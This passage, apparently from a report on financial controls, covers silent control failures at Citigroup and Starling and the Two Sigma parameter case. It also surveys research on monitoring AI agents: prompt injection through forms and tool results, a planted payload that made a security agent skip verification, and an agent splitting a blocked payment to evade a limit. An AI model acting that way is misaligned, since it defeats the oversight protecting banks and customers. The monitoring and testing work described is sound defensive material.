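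How a monitoring system ranks alerts also matters. In May 2018 an exchange rejected both halves of a Citigroup trade, a purchase and a matching sale of the same shares, because they were too large. The monitoring system neither linked the two rejections nor ranked alerts by value. Staff sent part of the purchase again but didn't see the rejected sale until after the closing auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

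Someone should also check the alerts that staff have closed. In its 2025 review of ten trading firms, the FCA found that some rechecked random samples of closed market-abuse alerts, which it considered good practice. At others, a few people handled so many alerts that they were under serious pressure.

### When a control fails silently

All six measures depend on the control running. In January 2021 Citigroup's engineers switched off some checks in its order router because CitiSmart already performed them. A software bug also disabled the router's control against duplicate orders and its volume and price checks. In May the router began sending about 600 orders a second in one share. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the control that would have sent it was off. The exchange noticed the problem first, and the router had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time Citigroup stopped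 it.

Starling's control failed for much longer. British law forbids banks to serve people under financial sanctions, and the government names these people on a public register called the Consolidated List. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling, from 20 July 2017 the bank's software compared its individual customers only with listed people who had UK citizenship or residence. That was 39 of the 3,088 people on the list, or 1.3%.

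On 30 January 2023, during a review of the whole screening process, Starling's compliance and risk staff noticed that the system had produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers since 1 July 2022. The bank corrected the settings on 10 February and rescreened all 3.5 million customers within two weeks, which generated about 48,000 alerts. At least one person on the sanctions list had opened an account. A separate review of old payments, which Starling had screened with a tool designed for customers, found several potential sanctions breaches.

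An earlier clue came in March 2021, when the FCA wrote to Starling that, despite a broader written policy, the bank screened customers only against listed people known to live in the UK or have links to it. Starling had accepted some of this risk, so staff may have thought the narrow scope was deliberate. Either way, comparing the policy with the software's settings would have revealed the discrepancy. Starling had no formal method for testing the screening, no record that anyone had tested it, and no regular figures on the number of alerts. The FCA fined the bank about £29 million and called its sanctions controls "shockingly lax", and Starling Bank (2024) fully accepted the findings.

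The fine also covered accounts that Starling opened for high-risk customers after agreeing with the FCA in September 2021 not to do so. It opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 of these customers. In July 2022 it discovered that one control had not updated correctly, and that 294 people it had previously removed over financial crime had opened new accounts. The engineers responsible for the necessary software changes did not know about the agreement.

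Starling later began automated daily checks of its compliance with the agreement, and breaches fell sharply. A lender can use separate code to search each day's new loans for any that its rules should have refused. This works even when a rule has stopped running.

### How long a control can stay silent

A control that rarely fires may be broken even if it still runs, as Starling's did. To find out, a bank needs an expected number of alerts. If a control normally produces λ alerts a day, independently of one another, the chance of none in t days is

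e^(−λt).

This falls to 1% when t is about 4.6 / λ. For a control that fires once a week on average, 32 days without firing should start an investigation.

Starling's rescreening produced about 14 alerts per 1,000 customers. At that rate, a bank that screens 1,000 new customers a day has about a one in a million chance of a day without alerts. Starling went 214 days without an alert. The rate for new customers could be lower, because the rescreening also covered people who had joined years earlier, but even at a tenth of that rate, four days in a row without an alert would be suspicious.

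The expected number of alerts shouldn't come only from the control's own history. If alerts are proportional to the number of names in use, the faulty settings would have given the same bank one alert every six days, which would look normal after five years. Screening a sample of customers with a separately configured system gives a better estimate.

The count also has to be separate for each rule and each list. In November 2022 Starling had a backlog of customer screening alerts, presumably of other kinds, while its sanctions check on individuals produced nothing.

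This method fails for controls that should almost never fire. If a hard block on $4 billion baskets normally stops one order a year, more than four years must pass without a stop before the chance of seeing such a gap from a working block falls to 1%, so the bank has to test the block deliberately.

### Seeded test cases

A seeded test case is an invented case that a control ought to catch. To test sanctions screening, the bank creates a fictional customer record with the name and birth date of someone on the sanctions list, sends it through the live system and checks that an alert appears. A single test using a name picked at random from the full list would have had about a 99% chance of exposing Starling's fault, though a tester who always used a well-known British resident might never have found it.

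As with sampled chatbot logs, rare faults take far more random tests to find, so it's better to test every name automatically.

The test cases should include misspellings, alternative spellings of foreign names and missing birth dates, each with an expected hit rate. An exact copy of a listed name should always produce an alert, so a single miss justifies an investigation. If the software normally catches 95 of 100 misspelt names, a drop to 94 is probably chance, but 88 is more than three standard deviations too low. The same method works for a guardrail on a language model, with prohibited requests in place of names.

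Banks also need to check that the whole list has loaded. The simplest way is to compare the number of entries in the software with the number the government has published, and to compare hashes if the bank's file should be identical to the published one. This might not have caught Starling's fault, because the FCA attributes it to settings that affected the matching. All 3,088 names could have been in the database while the software used only 39. The count therefore has to cover the names that the software compares with customers.

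A test case based on yesterday's additions to the sanctions list also shows whether the system is using the latest version. Starling screened customers only after they had opened an account, and then only once every 14 days, so a newly sanctioned customer could have gone unnoticed for two weeks even with the right settings. The bank now screens daily and uses version control for its lists.

A good test continues until a person has dealt with the alert, so it also reveals filters that delete alerts and desks with nobody on duty. Citigroup tested each trading system separately and never followed an order from one to the next after a trader had overridden a warning. It could have sent a $444 billion basket through test copies of PTE and CitiSmart, disconnected from the exchanges, and checked whether anyone called about it. In a live system, test cases need a hidden label so that the bank doesn't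 report a fictional customer to the authorities or count one in its statistics.

Passing these tests shows only that the control catches the kinds of case someone thought to test. Staff should therefore add every case the control misses in real use to the test set.

### What stricter blocks cost

If a bank made every soft block hard, it would refuse a lot of legitimate business. Stricter screening also affects legitimate customers. Looser name-matching catches more misspellings, but it makes more innocent customers wait while someone checks who they are. Reviewing alerts also takes staff time. If each of Starling's 48,000 alerts took ten minutes to review, the work took 8,000 hours, nearly five years for one employee. The review of past payments produced 795,712 alerts from about 4 million payments.

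A hard block can also cause a loss if it stops only part of a transaction, as the exchange's rejections did in 2018. On 2 May 2022 PTE removed 58 orders from the basket and let the trader send the other 291. When a sixth of a basket's orders break limits that no normal order approaches, it would be safer to hold back the whole basket, because the other orders are probably wrong too. Even if they are correct, a partial basket is a poor hedge.

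A compromise is to have three levels. Slightly unusual baskets produce a warning, very unusual ones need a second person's approval, and the software refuses those with no plausible business reason. Suppose a desk sends 50 baskets a day and one in 1,000 is legitimate but unusual enough to need approval. The desk would need a colleague's approval about once a month, which is little extra work to avoid a $48 million loss. The warning should begin with the basket's total value and require the trader to type that figure, because someone typing 444,000,000,000 is much more likely to notice the mistake than someone clicking a button.

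European rules allow this. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* says ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks as well. The guidance draws on a review prompted by the 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that the review found most firms had pre-trade controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* says firms should support their limits with quantitative evidence. Firms could start with override rates and the sizes of past legitimate orders.

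Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, reports that Britain's FCA told wholesale banks in November 2026 to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls, after failures had led to unintended trading positions and to gaps in monitoring that the banks had not detected.

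## Monitoring AI agents: a customer-identification deployment and two experiments

Citigroup and Starling could have written down every step that an order or a customer record was supposed to go through. An agent chooses some of its steps as it works, so a bank can't list them all beforehand. The bank can still check each action before the agent takes it, and compare the whole sequence with the agent's normal behaviour.

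In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe AI agents that carry out identity ("know your customer") checks for a US consumer credit product. The three are consultants who helped to deploy the system. Outsiders can't verify the results because the company that runs the system keeps its records confidential, and the paper gives no detection or false positive rates.

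### How the agents handle an application

The old process combined fixed rules with human reviewers. It handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days. In the new process, an orchestrating agent calls four other agents in a set order to verify the identity document, fetch credit-bureau data, check whether the policy on bank transfers applies, and decide whether the applicant needs extra verification. The orchestrator then recommends accepting the applicant, rejecting them or referring them to a person, and gives reasons.

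About four in five cases now finish the same day. The rest go to a reviewer and take up to a week, which may be slower than before. Roughly one in nine applicants is not admitted at all, because the product requires both a working phone number and a working email address and they have only one. About 71% of all applicants therefore finish the same day, but a dashboard that counts only admitted cases would leave out the applicants who were not admitted.

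The threat model covers six problems, all of which financial regulation makes more serious. One is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a document or form. A successful injection at a lender can also make the rejection letter false, because US law requires the letter to give the factors that actually decided the case. The other problems are software accounts with too many permissions, actions that nobody can trace, misuse of tools, customer data leaving the permitted location, and the lack of a natural checkpoint. An agent calls tools in the middle of its reasoning, so the developers used the layer that passes on those calls as the checkpoint.

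They then set five invariants:

| Invariant | Condition | What the software does when it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuity | Every tool call, policy look-up, model call and decision has the same case identifier | Finds a gap in the case's sequence numbers |
| Least privilege | An agent uses only the tools that its role and workflow allow | Refuses the call and logs the refusal |
| Current policy | Every decision uses a policy version that is approved and in force | Stops and logs that it found no valid policy |
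| Redaction | No raw document or personal data reaches the language model | Stops before the model call and logs the violation |
| Reconstruction | The case identifier alone is enough to recover the whole basis of the decision | Sends the case to a human reviewer |

The software logs each tool call before it starts and again when it finishes, so a crash in between leaves an unmatched entry. Guda and colleagues prove that their final check passes a case exactly when all five invariants hold. The proof assumes that no tool or model call bypasses the checkpoint, that the permissions are correct and that nobody can alter the log. It covers only the records, so a case can pass every check and still end in the wrong decision.

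### A fault that looked normal

The system's most serious failure in production involved no attacker. The compliance team dropped the extra verification for applicants above a certain credit score. The new policy document reached the system, but a person had to approve it before the agents could use it, and until then they kept applying the old rule. Internal auditors found the problem. The system's own monitoring had missed it. (The paper contradicts itself on whether the company already had the approval step or added it afterwards.)

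A drift monitor would have detected nothing, because the agents were behaving as they had the week before. The problem showed in the share of applicants sent for extra verification, which should have fallen after the policy changed but didn't. Whoever changes a rule should therefore predict how the change will affect the figures, and the monitor should send an alert if that effect doesn't appear.

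Guda and colleagues suggest treating an update awaiting approval as a sign that the current version may be out of date, and sending the affected cases to a person. An alert based on the age of the oldest unapproved update would take less work and would probably have been enough here.

Internal reviews also found that the agents' accounts had far more permissions than any case required, and that the logs of tool calls didn't show which case each call belonged to. To fix the logs, engineers had to change and retest every tool to accept a case identifier. Requiring one from the start would have been much less work.

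### What a guardrail should log

The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* draws on more than thirty uses of generative AI at the association's members. Its cover is dated May 2025, but Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* gives 24 March 2026 as the publication date. According to the handbook, a filter can search for fixed phrases, score each text, or have a second language model judge it. The software may then refuse the request, have the model answer again, or add a warning to the answer.

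The log needs to distinguish these outcomes. A customer can't tell an answer that passed first time from one that the software rejected twice before accepting, but a rise in second and third attempts suggests that the model is getting worse.

Blocks need to be counted separately for each rule. Suppose an agent's rule against paying unknown recipients normally blocks five payments a day, and a filter for offensive language blocks 200 messages. If blocked payments rise to 25 and blocked messages fall to 180, the total is still 205, so it doesn't show the increase in blocked payments.

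A filter that scores texts should also record near misses. If it blocks at 0.80, and the number of requests scoring between 0.70 and 0.80 triples while the number of blocks stays the same, someone may be rewording requests until they pass. A new product that prompts borderline questions could cause the same increase, so a person has to read some of the near misses.

Retries after a block are informative because an agent usually keeps trying to finish its task. If a control blocks a $12,000 payment and the agent then requests two payments of $6,000, it may simply have read the error message and found a way around the limit. The bank wants to know about this whatever the reason, and it can only detect it if the log links the blocked payment and the two smaller requests to the same task.

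Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, explains why software should record attempts separately from completed actions. A monitor that treats a blocked attempt as a permanent violation will reject every later request in the task, including valid ones. Resetting the monitor after each block can also cause problems, because it may erase approvals that later steps depend on.

Ferrando also shows why disagreement between checkers belongs in the log. A scripted test used two monitors on 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. One checked whether an approval and a recent backup had preceded a risky repair, and the other read the text and destination of outgoing reports. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe ones.

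In one of the six, the application had wrongly labelled a report as free of secrets. The first monitor relied on the label and allowed the report, while the second found the secret in the text. A log that recorded only "blocked" would not reveal the labelling error. The test is too small to show much about false alarms, since a monitor that wrongly blocks 10% of safe requests would still have about a 5% chance of blocking none of 28.

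Banks can check whether the guardrail is right by looking at how often human reviewers reverse its decisions. The Association of Banks in Singapore advises banks to document what their reviewers decide. A bank can interpret the share of blocks that reviewers reverse in the same way as Citigroup's override rate. Reversals of decisions to allow an action are more worrying, but reviewers only find these mistakes if they also check allowed actions. The handbook recommends random samples or complete checks, depending on the risk.

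Tool calls refused for lack of permission are rare enough to examine one by one. If an agent that checks identity documents requests a payment tool, which it has no reason to use, the cause may be a planning error or instructions hidden in an applicant's form. At the lender that Guda and colleagues describe, the agents' accounts originally had such broad permissions that many unnecessary requests would have succeeded, so even a count of zero refusals would not have shown that the agents were requesting only the tools they needed.

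### When the number of blocks falls

The number of blocks is the number of prohibited requests multiplied by the share that the guardrail catches. A manager who sees only the number of blocks can't tell which of the two has changed. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Prohibited requests a day | Share caught | Blocks | Let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 120 | 90% | 108 | 12 |
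| Fewer attempts | 60 | 90% | 54 | 6 |
| Weaker guardrail | 120 | 45% | 54 | 66 |
| More attempts, weaker guardrail | 240 | 45% | 108 | 132 |

The number of blocked requests halves both when users behave better and when the guardrail gets worse, but in the second case more than five times as many prohibited requests get through. In the last row, the number of blocked requests is unchanged, although this is the worst case for the bank.

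The bank can tell these situations apart with seeded test cases, the invented violations that could have exposed Starling's fault. If the bank sends 100 of them through the guardrail each day, the guardrail should catch about 90. If it catches only about 45, it has weakened, whatever real users are doing. Possible causes include a supplier's update that changed the text format, a loosened threshold, or a new app whose requests bypass the filter.

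Alerts on the number of blocks should therefore trigger when the count is unusually low as well as when it is unusually high. If the requests are independent, a daily count that averages 108 has a standard deviation of about 10, so 54 is about five standard deviations below the average. The Singapore handbook recommends preparing responses to such deviations, such as returning to a manual process, a backup model or an earlier version.

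### TraceAegis: learning the usual order of steps

A guardrail checks one message or action at a time, but some faults show up only in a sequence of them. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns normal sequences from traces. It needs only the gateway's record of which tools the agent called, in what order, and with what inputs and results, so a bank could use it on a supplier's agent without seeing the prompts or the model's reasoning.

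TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels. One of the test agents helps a clinic direct patients to departments. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks for suitable departments, and collects a checklist from each. In some runs it collects the orthopaedics checklist before the psychiatry one, and in others it does the reverse, so TraceAegis places the two on the same level and ignores their order. It then splits each run into short units, such as "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics".

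Next, a language model writes a rule for each type of unit. If patients with knee pain and patients with arm pain both went to orthopaedics in earlier runs, the rule might be that these symptoms justify an orthopaedic visit. The detector flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit. If every unit is familiar, a language model checks whether the conditions in the rules hold. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this second check, even though its steps are in a normal order.

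The researchers tested this on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs took unfamiliar paths. In these, either the user had asked for something outside the agent's job, such as a search for sensitive files, or a tool had returned malicious instructions. The other half followed familiar paths with the wrong content. For example, the purchasing agent sent a request for a "supplier audit service" to the equipment division. All the anomalies were artificial and none of the data came from finance, although several of the researchers work at Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay.

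The paper doesn't give false alarm rates, so those below are calculated from its precision, recall and accuracy figures, which imply a test on equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs. The baseline was the same language model working alone.

| Detector | Clinic: anomalies caught | Clinic: normal runs flagged | Purchasing: anomalies caught | Purchasing: normal runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
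| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 78% | 5% | 76% | 4% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 58% | 16% | 39% | 5% |
| TraceAegis with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 16% | 86% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B alone | 76% | 52% | 35% | 1% |
| TraceAegis with Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |

TraceAegis caught more anomalies in every pairing, but didn't always reduce false alarms. With Gemma on the purchasing task, it doubled detection but raised false alarms from about 1% to 22%. A bank would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the underlying model.

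Splitting the runs into units mattered most. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 flagged about half of the clinic's normal runs, because the rules mixed up visits to different departments. On the purchasing task, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 caught all 150 runs with unfamiliar paths but missed 20 of the 150 that followed a familiar path with wrong content. Runs of the second kind may be closer to what banks worry about, since a fraudulent payment usually takes the same steps as a legitimate one.

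The researchers also tried TraceAegis at an unnamed technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in code. The company's testers planted 140 disturbances, and the detector found 132. In one disturbance, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. The paper doesn't report how many normal runs the detector flagged there or what it costs to run.

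The method has another weakness for a lender. New runs can add to its baseline of normal behaviour but never remove anything from it. If the lender forbids a procedure it used to allow, the old procedure will still count as normal until someone rebuilds the baseline. The detector would therefore have accepted the outdated identity checks.

### TrajAD: finding the faulty step

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, took the opposite approach and trained a detector on examples of faulty runs. From the task and each step's reasoning, action and result, the detector predicts whether the run is faulty and, if so, which step went wrong first. The agent can then return to the point before the error instead of starting again.

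Collections of faulty runs are scarce, so the researchers made their own. They began with 37,625 successful runs from an existing dataset that covers reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. After filtering, they changed one step in each run and had a language model continue from the error. About a third of the resulting runs failed at the task, a third wasted steps (for example, by looping), and a third carried on after the task had become impossible or unnecessary. Because the researchers had chosen which step to change, they knew where the error was without labelling anything by hand. People who checked 500 examples agreed with the location of the error in 94.5% of them.

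The final dataset has 63,484 runs, half normal and half faulty. Again, every anomaly was synthetic and none of the five areas was finance.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Error located and described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrajAD (4 billion parameters) | 82.9% | 82.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, the same model untrained for this task | 79.1% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 5.8% |
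| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 3.3% |

If precision and recall refer to the faulty runs, TrajAD wrongly flagged about 17% of normal runs. This estimate is rough because it depends on how the researchers averaged their scores, but the rate is still high for a system that interrupts the agent whenever it flags something.

In the last column, an answer counts as correct only if it gives the right step number and its description of the error resembles the correct one. The researchers added the second requirement because models in early trials scored around 71.5% on the step number alone, often without identifying what was wrong with the step.

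The comparison shows that training on faulty runs helps a small model a great deal. It shows little about today's strongest models, because all the baselines were small models from 2024 and 2025. The detector did best when trained on 50,000 runs and got worse with 60,000, and a model twice the size did no better.

The experiment most useful to a bank tested the detector on an unfamiliar area. A version trained without the simulated physical tasks detected anomalies in them almost as well as the fully trained version, with a combined score of 83.1% against 83.8%, but it located and described only 38% of the errors, compared with 53%. A detector trained on other work might therefore flag a loan agent's faulty run without identifying the step that went wrong.

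The training ran on a single Nvidia A100 chip. A model this small needs little computing power to run, though the paper gives no cost or delay for each check. The detector also needs the agent's reasoning, which some suppliers don't disclose. Going back a step works in a simulation, but a bank can't undo a payment that has already reached another bank.

### A monitor that follows written rules

Rules need no training data. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain type of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money. They tested the rules on recorded runs from a public set of security tests rather than monitoring a live agent. Part of the set simulates a bank customer's assistant, so this test is closer to finance than those of TraceAegis and TrajAD, though its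 attacks are also artificial.

On the banking runs, the five rules together caught 97.4% of the successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of the normal runs. These false alarms occurred because a rule against transfers without approval flagged every transfer. None of the 6,899 runs that the researchers examined, all with the language model GPT-4o, contained an approval. A bank that fails to log its approvals would have the same problem.

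The researchers then refined the rule on transfers. The original version caught 79.2% of attacks by itself but also fired on 44% of normal runs. The new version flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the customer's account data. For example, it would allow a payment to a regular supplier but flag one to an unfamiliar account after an email asked the agent to "pay the March difference". False alarms fell to 24% of normal runs, and detection fell to 70% of attacks. With only 25 normal banking runs, the true false alarm rate could be between about 12% and 43%, but runs with other language models also showed a clear improvement.

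Reviewers can see why a written rule fired by reading it. Written rules are also fast. In Ferrando's timings, connecting one monitor to a tool added about 0.3 milliseconds to each call, not counting the time a complex rule takes to evaluate. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence that has a language model judge risky operations, is slower. On programming tasks, it added 38% to the cost and lengthened the average task from 60 to 108 seconds.

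*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple checks on a tool's inputs and the state of the database can help agents complete a larger share of their tasks, because the checks stop silent errors that would have ruined the result. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from similar checks, so a bank shouldn't count on this benefit. The same paper notes that developers usually test each enforcement system on their own benchmark, which makes published detection rates hard to compare.

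### Ten thousand false alarms a day

The two experiments and the replay all used far more anomalies than a bank would see. Suppose a bank's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. It will catch 9.5 harmful actions a day on average and raise about 10,000 false alerts. The share of alerts that are genuine is

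πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Here it comes to 0.095%, or about one alert in 1,050.

If each alert takes five minutes, the bank needs around 104 people working eight hours a day to review them. Each reviewer would see a genuine case about once every 11 working days, and would probably learn to click alerts away, as traders did at Citigroup. The computing costs much less than the reviewers. At the prices in *AgentBouncer*, a million judgements by a language model would cost less than $500.

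Catching more of the harmful actions wouldn't solve this, because a detector that caught all ten would still raise 10,000 false alerts. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

A detector with 93% precision in an experiment can therefore be far less precise in use. TraceAegis judges whole runs, and the purchasing agent made about nine tool calls in each, so a million actions would be about 111,000 runs. A false positive rate of 7% would then produce nearly 7,800 false alerts a day. If the ten harmful actions fell in ten different runs, about one alert in 830 would be genuine. The same detector could be quite usable at a lender with 100 cases a day, where it would raise about seven false alerts.

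Tests of this size also can't prove that a detector is good enough for the larger bank. Even if a detector flagged none of 300 normal runs, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 1%. But the bank can measure the rate itself by running the detector for a few weeks without acting on its alerts, because almost every action is normal and so almost every alert will be false.

### Risk tiers, combined signals and holds

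The most effective remedy is to stop treating all actions alike. The Singapore handbook gives the example of an assistant that directs users to forms, which may need only occasional checks, and one that approves reimbursements, which may need comprehensive human monitoring. A bank can make its detector less sensitive for actions that do little harm. With invented but plausible figures, the result might look like this:

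| Type of action | Actions a day | Harmful | Detection rate | False positive rate | False alerts | Harmful actions caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look-ups and drafts | 900,000 | 1 | 40% | 0.01% | 90 | 0.4 |
| Changed records, messages to customers | 95,000 | 2 | 80% | 0.1% | 95 | 1.6 |
| Payments and new accounts | 5,000 | 7 | 95% | 1% | 50 | 6.65 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10 | | | 235 | 8.65 |

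The bank now has 235 false alerts a day instead of 10,000, which three people can review, but it misses about 1.4 harmful actions a day instead of 0.5. This works only if the harm is concentrated in the last group. If most of the harmful actions were look-ups because someone was using an agent to copy customer data, the detector would miss more than half of them. Limiting how many customer records one task may read would help in that case.

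Combining detectors can also reduce false alarms. Suppose a second detector catches 90% of harmful actions, also has a false positive rate of 1%, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. If the bank investigates only the actions that both detectors flag, false alerts fall from 10,000 to 100, and the bank still catches about 8.6 of the ten harmful actions. If it investigates every action that either detector flags, it catches almost all ten but gets about 19,900 false alerts.

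In practice, two language models that read the same trace will often flag the same unusual but legitimate request. If the second detector repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms, 1,000 remain instead of 100. False alarms overlap less when the signals come from different parts of the system, such as an unusual sequence of steps, a recipient who is new to the customer's account, and a login at an odd hour.

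When an action is too costly to allow before anyone reviews the alert, the software can hold it until a person decides. The earlier formula for halting a system also applies to holding a single payment. If a hold costs $5 in staff time and inconvenience and prevents a $2,000 loss when the alert is genuine, it is worthwhile as long as at least 0.25% of alerts are genuine. Only 0.095% of the original detector's alerts were genuine, so holding every flagged action would have cost more than it saved. In the table's last group, nearly 12% are genuine, so the bank should hold all of those payments and new accounts.

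The limit above which payments count as costly should apply to the total for a task or recipient, because an agent that has failed to send $12,000 may try again in smaller amounts. If no reviewer answers, the bank should refuse the held payment. Releasing it automatically after an hour would let harmful payments through when the evening shift is understaffed. A refusal may cause the customer to miss a deadline, so the bank needs enough reviewers on duty to answer within minutes.

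## Two Sigma, 2021 to 2023: unapproved changes to live trading models

According to the SEC, a researcher at Two Sigma, a New York investment manager with more than $60 billion in assets, made dozens of unapproved changes to fourteen live trading models between November 2021 and August 2023. The researcher already had the access needed to edit the models' parameters, and the models kept producing believable forecasts. For someone with that access, a model's parameters are as easy to edit as a $12,000 limit on an agent's payments in a settings file. Unlike the failures at Knight, Equifax, Citigroup and Starling, this one involved machine learning.

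### Parameters outside the protected file

Two Sigma's researchers build models that forecast the prices of shares and other instruments, and its software trades on the forecasts. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* reports that the firm stored the models' code in a file called the Jar, which only its engineers could update. As machine learning produced more parameters, researchers began to put the larger sets in a database called celFS, which they and various other staff could read and write to.

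The code was therefore well protected, but much of what determined the models' behaviour was not. A line of code that multiplies a forecast by a parameter looks the same whether the parameter is 0.8 or zero, so reviewing the code or comparing its hash with the approved one would not reveal a change to the parameter.

### What a zero did to the forecasts

A fund with a hundred models gains little from another one that repeats their forecasts. Two Sigma's models therefore had decorrelation parameters, which remove the part of a new forecast that existing models already supply. In simplified form,

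f = g − β₁m₁ − β₂m₂ − …,

where g is the new model's raw forecast, m₁, m₂ and so on are the existing models' forecasts, and each β is a decorrelation parameter.

Suppose the one existing model forecasts that a share will rise by 2%. The new model's raw forecast is 1.9%, and β is 0.8. The software subtracts 0.8 × 2%, or 1.6%, and keeps the remaining 0.3% as new information. Together the two models forecast a rise of 2.3%. If somebody sets β to zero, the software subtracts nothing and the total becomes 3.9%. A fund that buys in proportion to the forecast would then buy about 70% more of the share than it intended, because it has counted much of the same information twice.

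The new model would also appear to supply almost half the total forecast instead of about an eighth. This matches the allegation in the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that the altered models effectively copied other models' forecasts while the firm believed they were unique. The changes also allegedly made Two Sigma trade in amounts and concentrations it had not planned.

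Betting more on the same forecasts increases both the possible gains and the possible losses. Some funds gained over $400 million and others lost about $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal* (Zuckerman and Chung, 2023) gave slightly higher figures, $450 million and $170 million, and reported that clients bore most of the losses. The funds that gained included some in which the firm's executives and employees invest.

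The changes increased the firm's total profit by more than $235 million. A monitor that tracked only that total would have shown an improvement, which few firms would investigate as closely as a loss.

### From the first warning to the discovery

In March 2019, a couple of employees pointed out that many colleagues could change the models' parameters without review or approval, according to Investment Executive's report on the SEC's January 2025 order. The unapproved changes began in November 2021.

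In May 2022 somebody accidentally overwrote data in celFS. That was probably the best opportunity to find the earlier changes. If engineers had responded by comparing every live parameter with its approved version, they could have found up to six months of unapproved edits.

Besides making direct edits, staff could file a ticket, a written request for a change, which the ticket system put into effect without anyone reviewing it. These changes would have looked properly controlled in a report on the share of changes that had a ticket.

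The SEC dates the discovery to August 2023, after Two Sigma began monitoring the database. Zuckerman and Chung reported that top executives found out that summer because the forecasts of some models were more correlated than expected, which was traced to the researcher. The accounts are compatible if the correlations raised suspicion and the database records showed who had made the changes. Either way, detection took about 21 months, and the firm had known about the weakness for more than four years.

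Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings and paid $90 million in penalties. The SEC faulted the firm for leaving a known weakness unfixed, a separate issue from whether an employee had deceived it.

### The case against the researcher

On 11 September 2025 federal prosecutors charged the researcher, Jian Wu, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and the SEC sued him the same day. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, Wu tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, changed their parameters after the firm approved them, and made further changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm discovered what he had done. Prosecutors say this inflated his pay for one year to about $23 million. ThinkAdvisor, citing his own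 court filing, reported that he was paid $2.8 million the year before.

In that December 2023 filing, Wu had denied responsibility for the losses and blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls". He said researchers often changed their models after deployment to fix technical problems, update data or improve efficiency. He also said that another group decided whether to use a model and how much weight to give it, according to *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss*. A person close to the matter told Zuckerman and Chung that Wu had only recalibrated the models, which firms may treat as more routine than altering them. The reporters couldn't establish whether Two Sigma had a policy against unauthorised recalibration.

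The SEC's findings about the firm support Wu's complaint that its controls were weak, but they don't explain the alleged attempt to hide the changes. If prosecutors proved that attempt, it would be hard to reconcile with routine maintenance. The fact that another group set the weights doesn't help Wu much either, because that group would have relied on figures from the approval process that no longer described the models.

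As Investment Executive noted when the charges were announced, nobody has proved the allegations, and Wu is presumed innocent of the criminal charges. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive, and there were no public reports of an arrest, plea or trial by early December 2026.

### Four checks and what each would have caught

Whether a change needs approval shouldn't depend on whether the firm calls it a "recalibration", because setting β to zero changes the trades either way. The four checks below all require a record of what the firm approved, but they handle the two routes into celFS differently.

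| Check | Direct edits | Ticketed edits | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the live parameters against the hash of the approved ones | Caught at the next comparison | Caught, unless the ticket system also updates the approved hash | Bad parameters that the firm approved, and changes reversed before the comparison |
| Every write matched to an approval | Caught | Missed if a ticket counts as an approval | Careless approvals, and writes that never reached the log |
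| Alert when a model's author writes to it | Caught, among many false alarms | Caught only if the log names the person who filed the ticket | A colleague acting for the author, and shared logins |
| Live correlation between models against the approved figure | Caught after enough forecasts | Caught after enough forecasts | Changes that don't affect the correlation |

A nightly hash comparison would have exposed the first direct edit, in November 2021, by the next morning. This check works best when parameters are supposed to stay fixed. If a model refits its parameters every month, the hash will change each time for legitimate reasons, and staff will learn to ignore the mismatch. For such a model, the firm can instead approve the fitting code and its data, and have a separate team rerun the fit. The result should match the live parameters, apart from any randomness in the fitting, which the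 team can remove by fixing the starting values.

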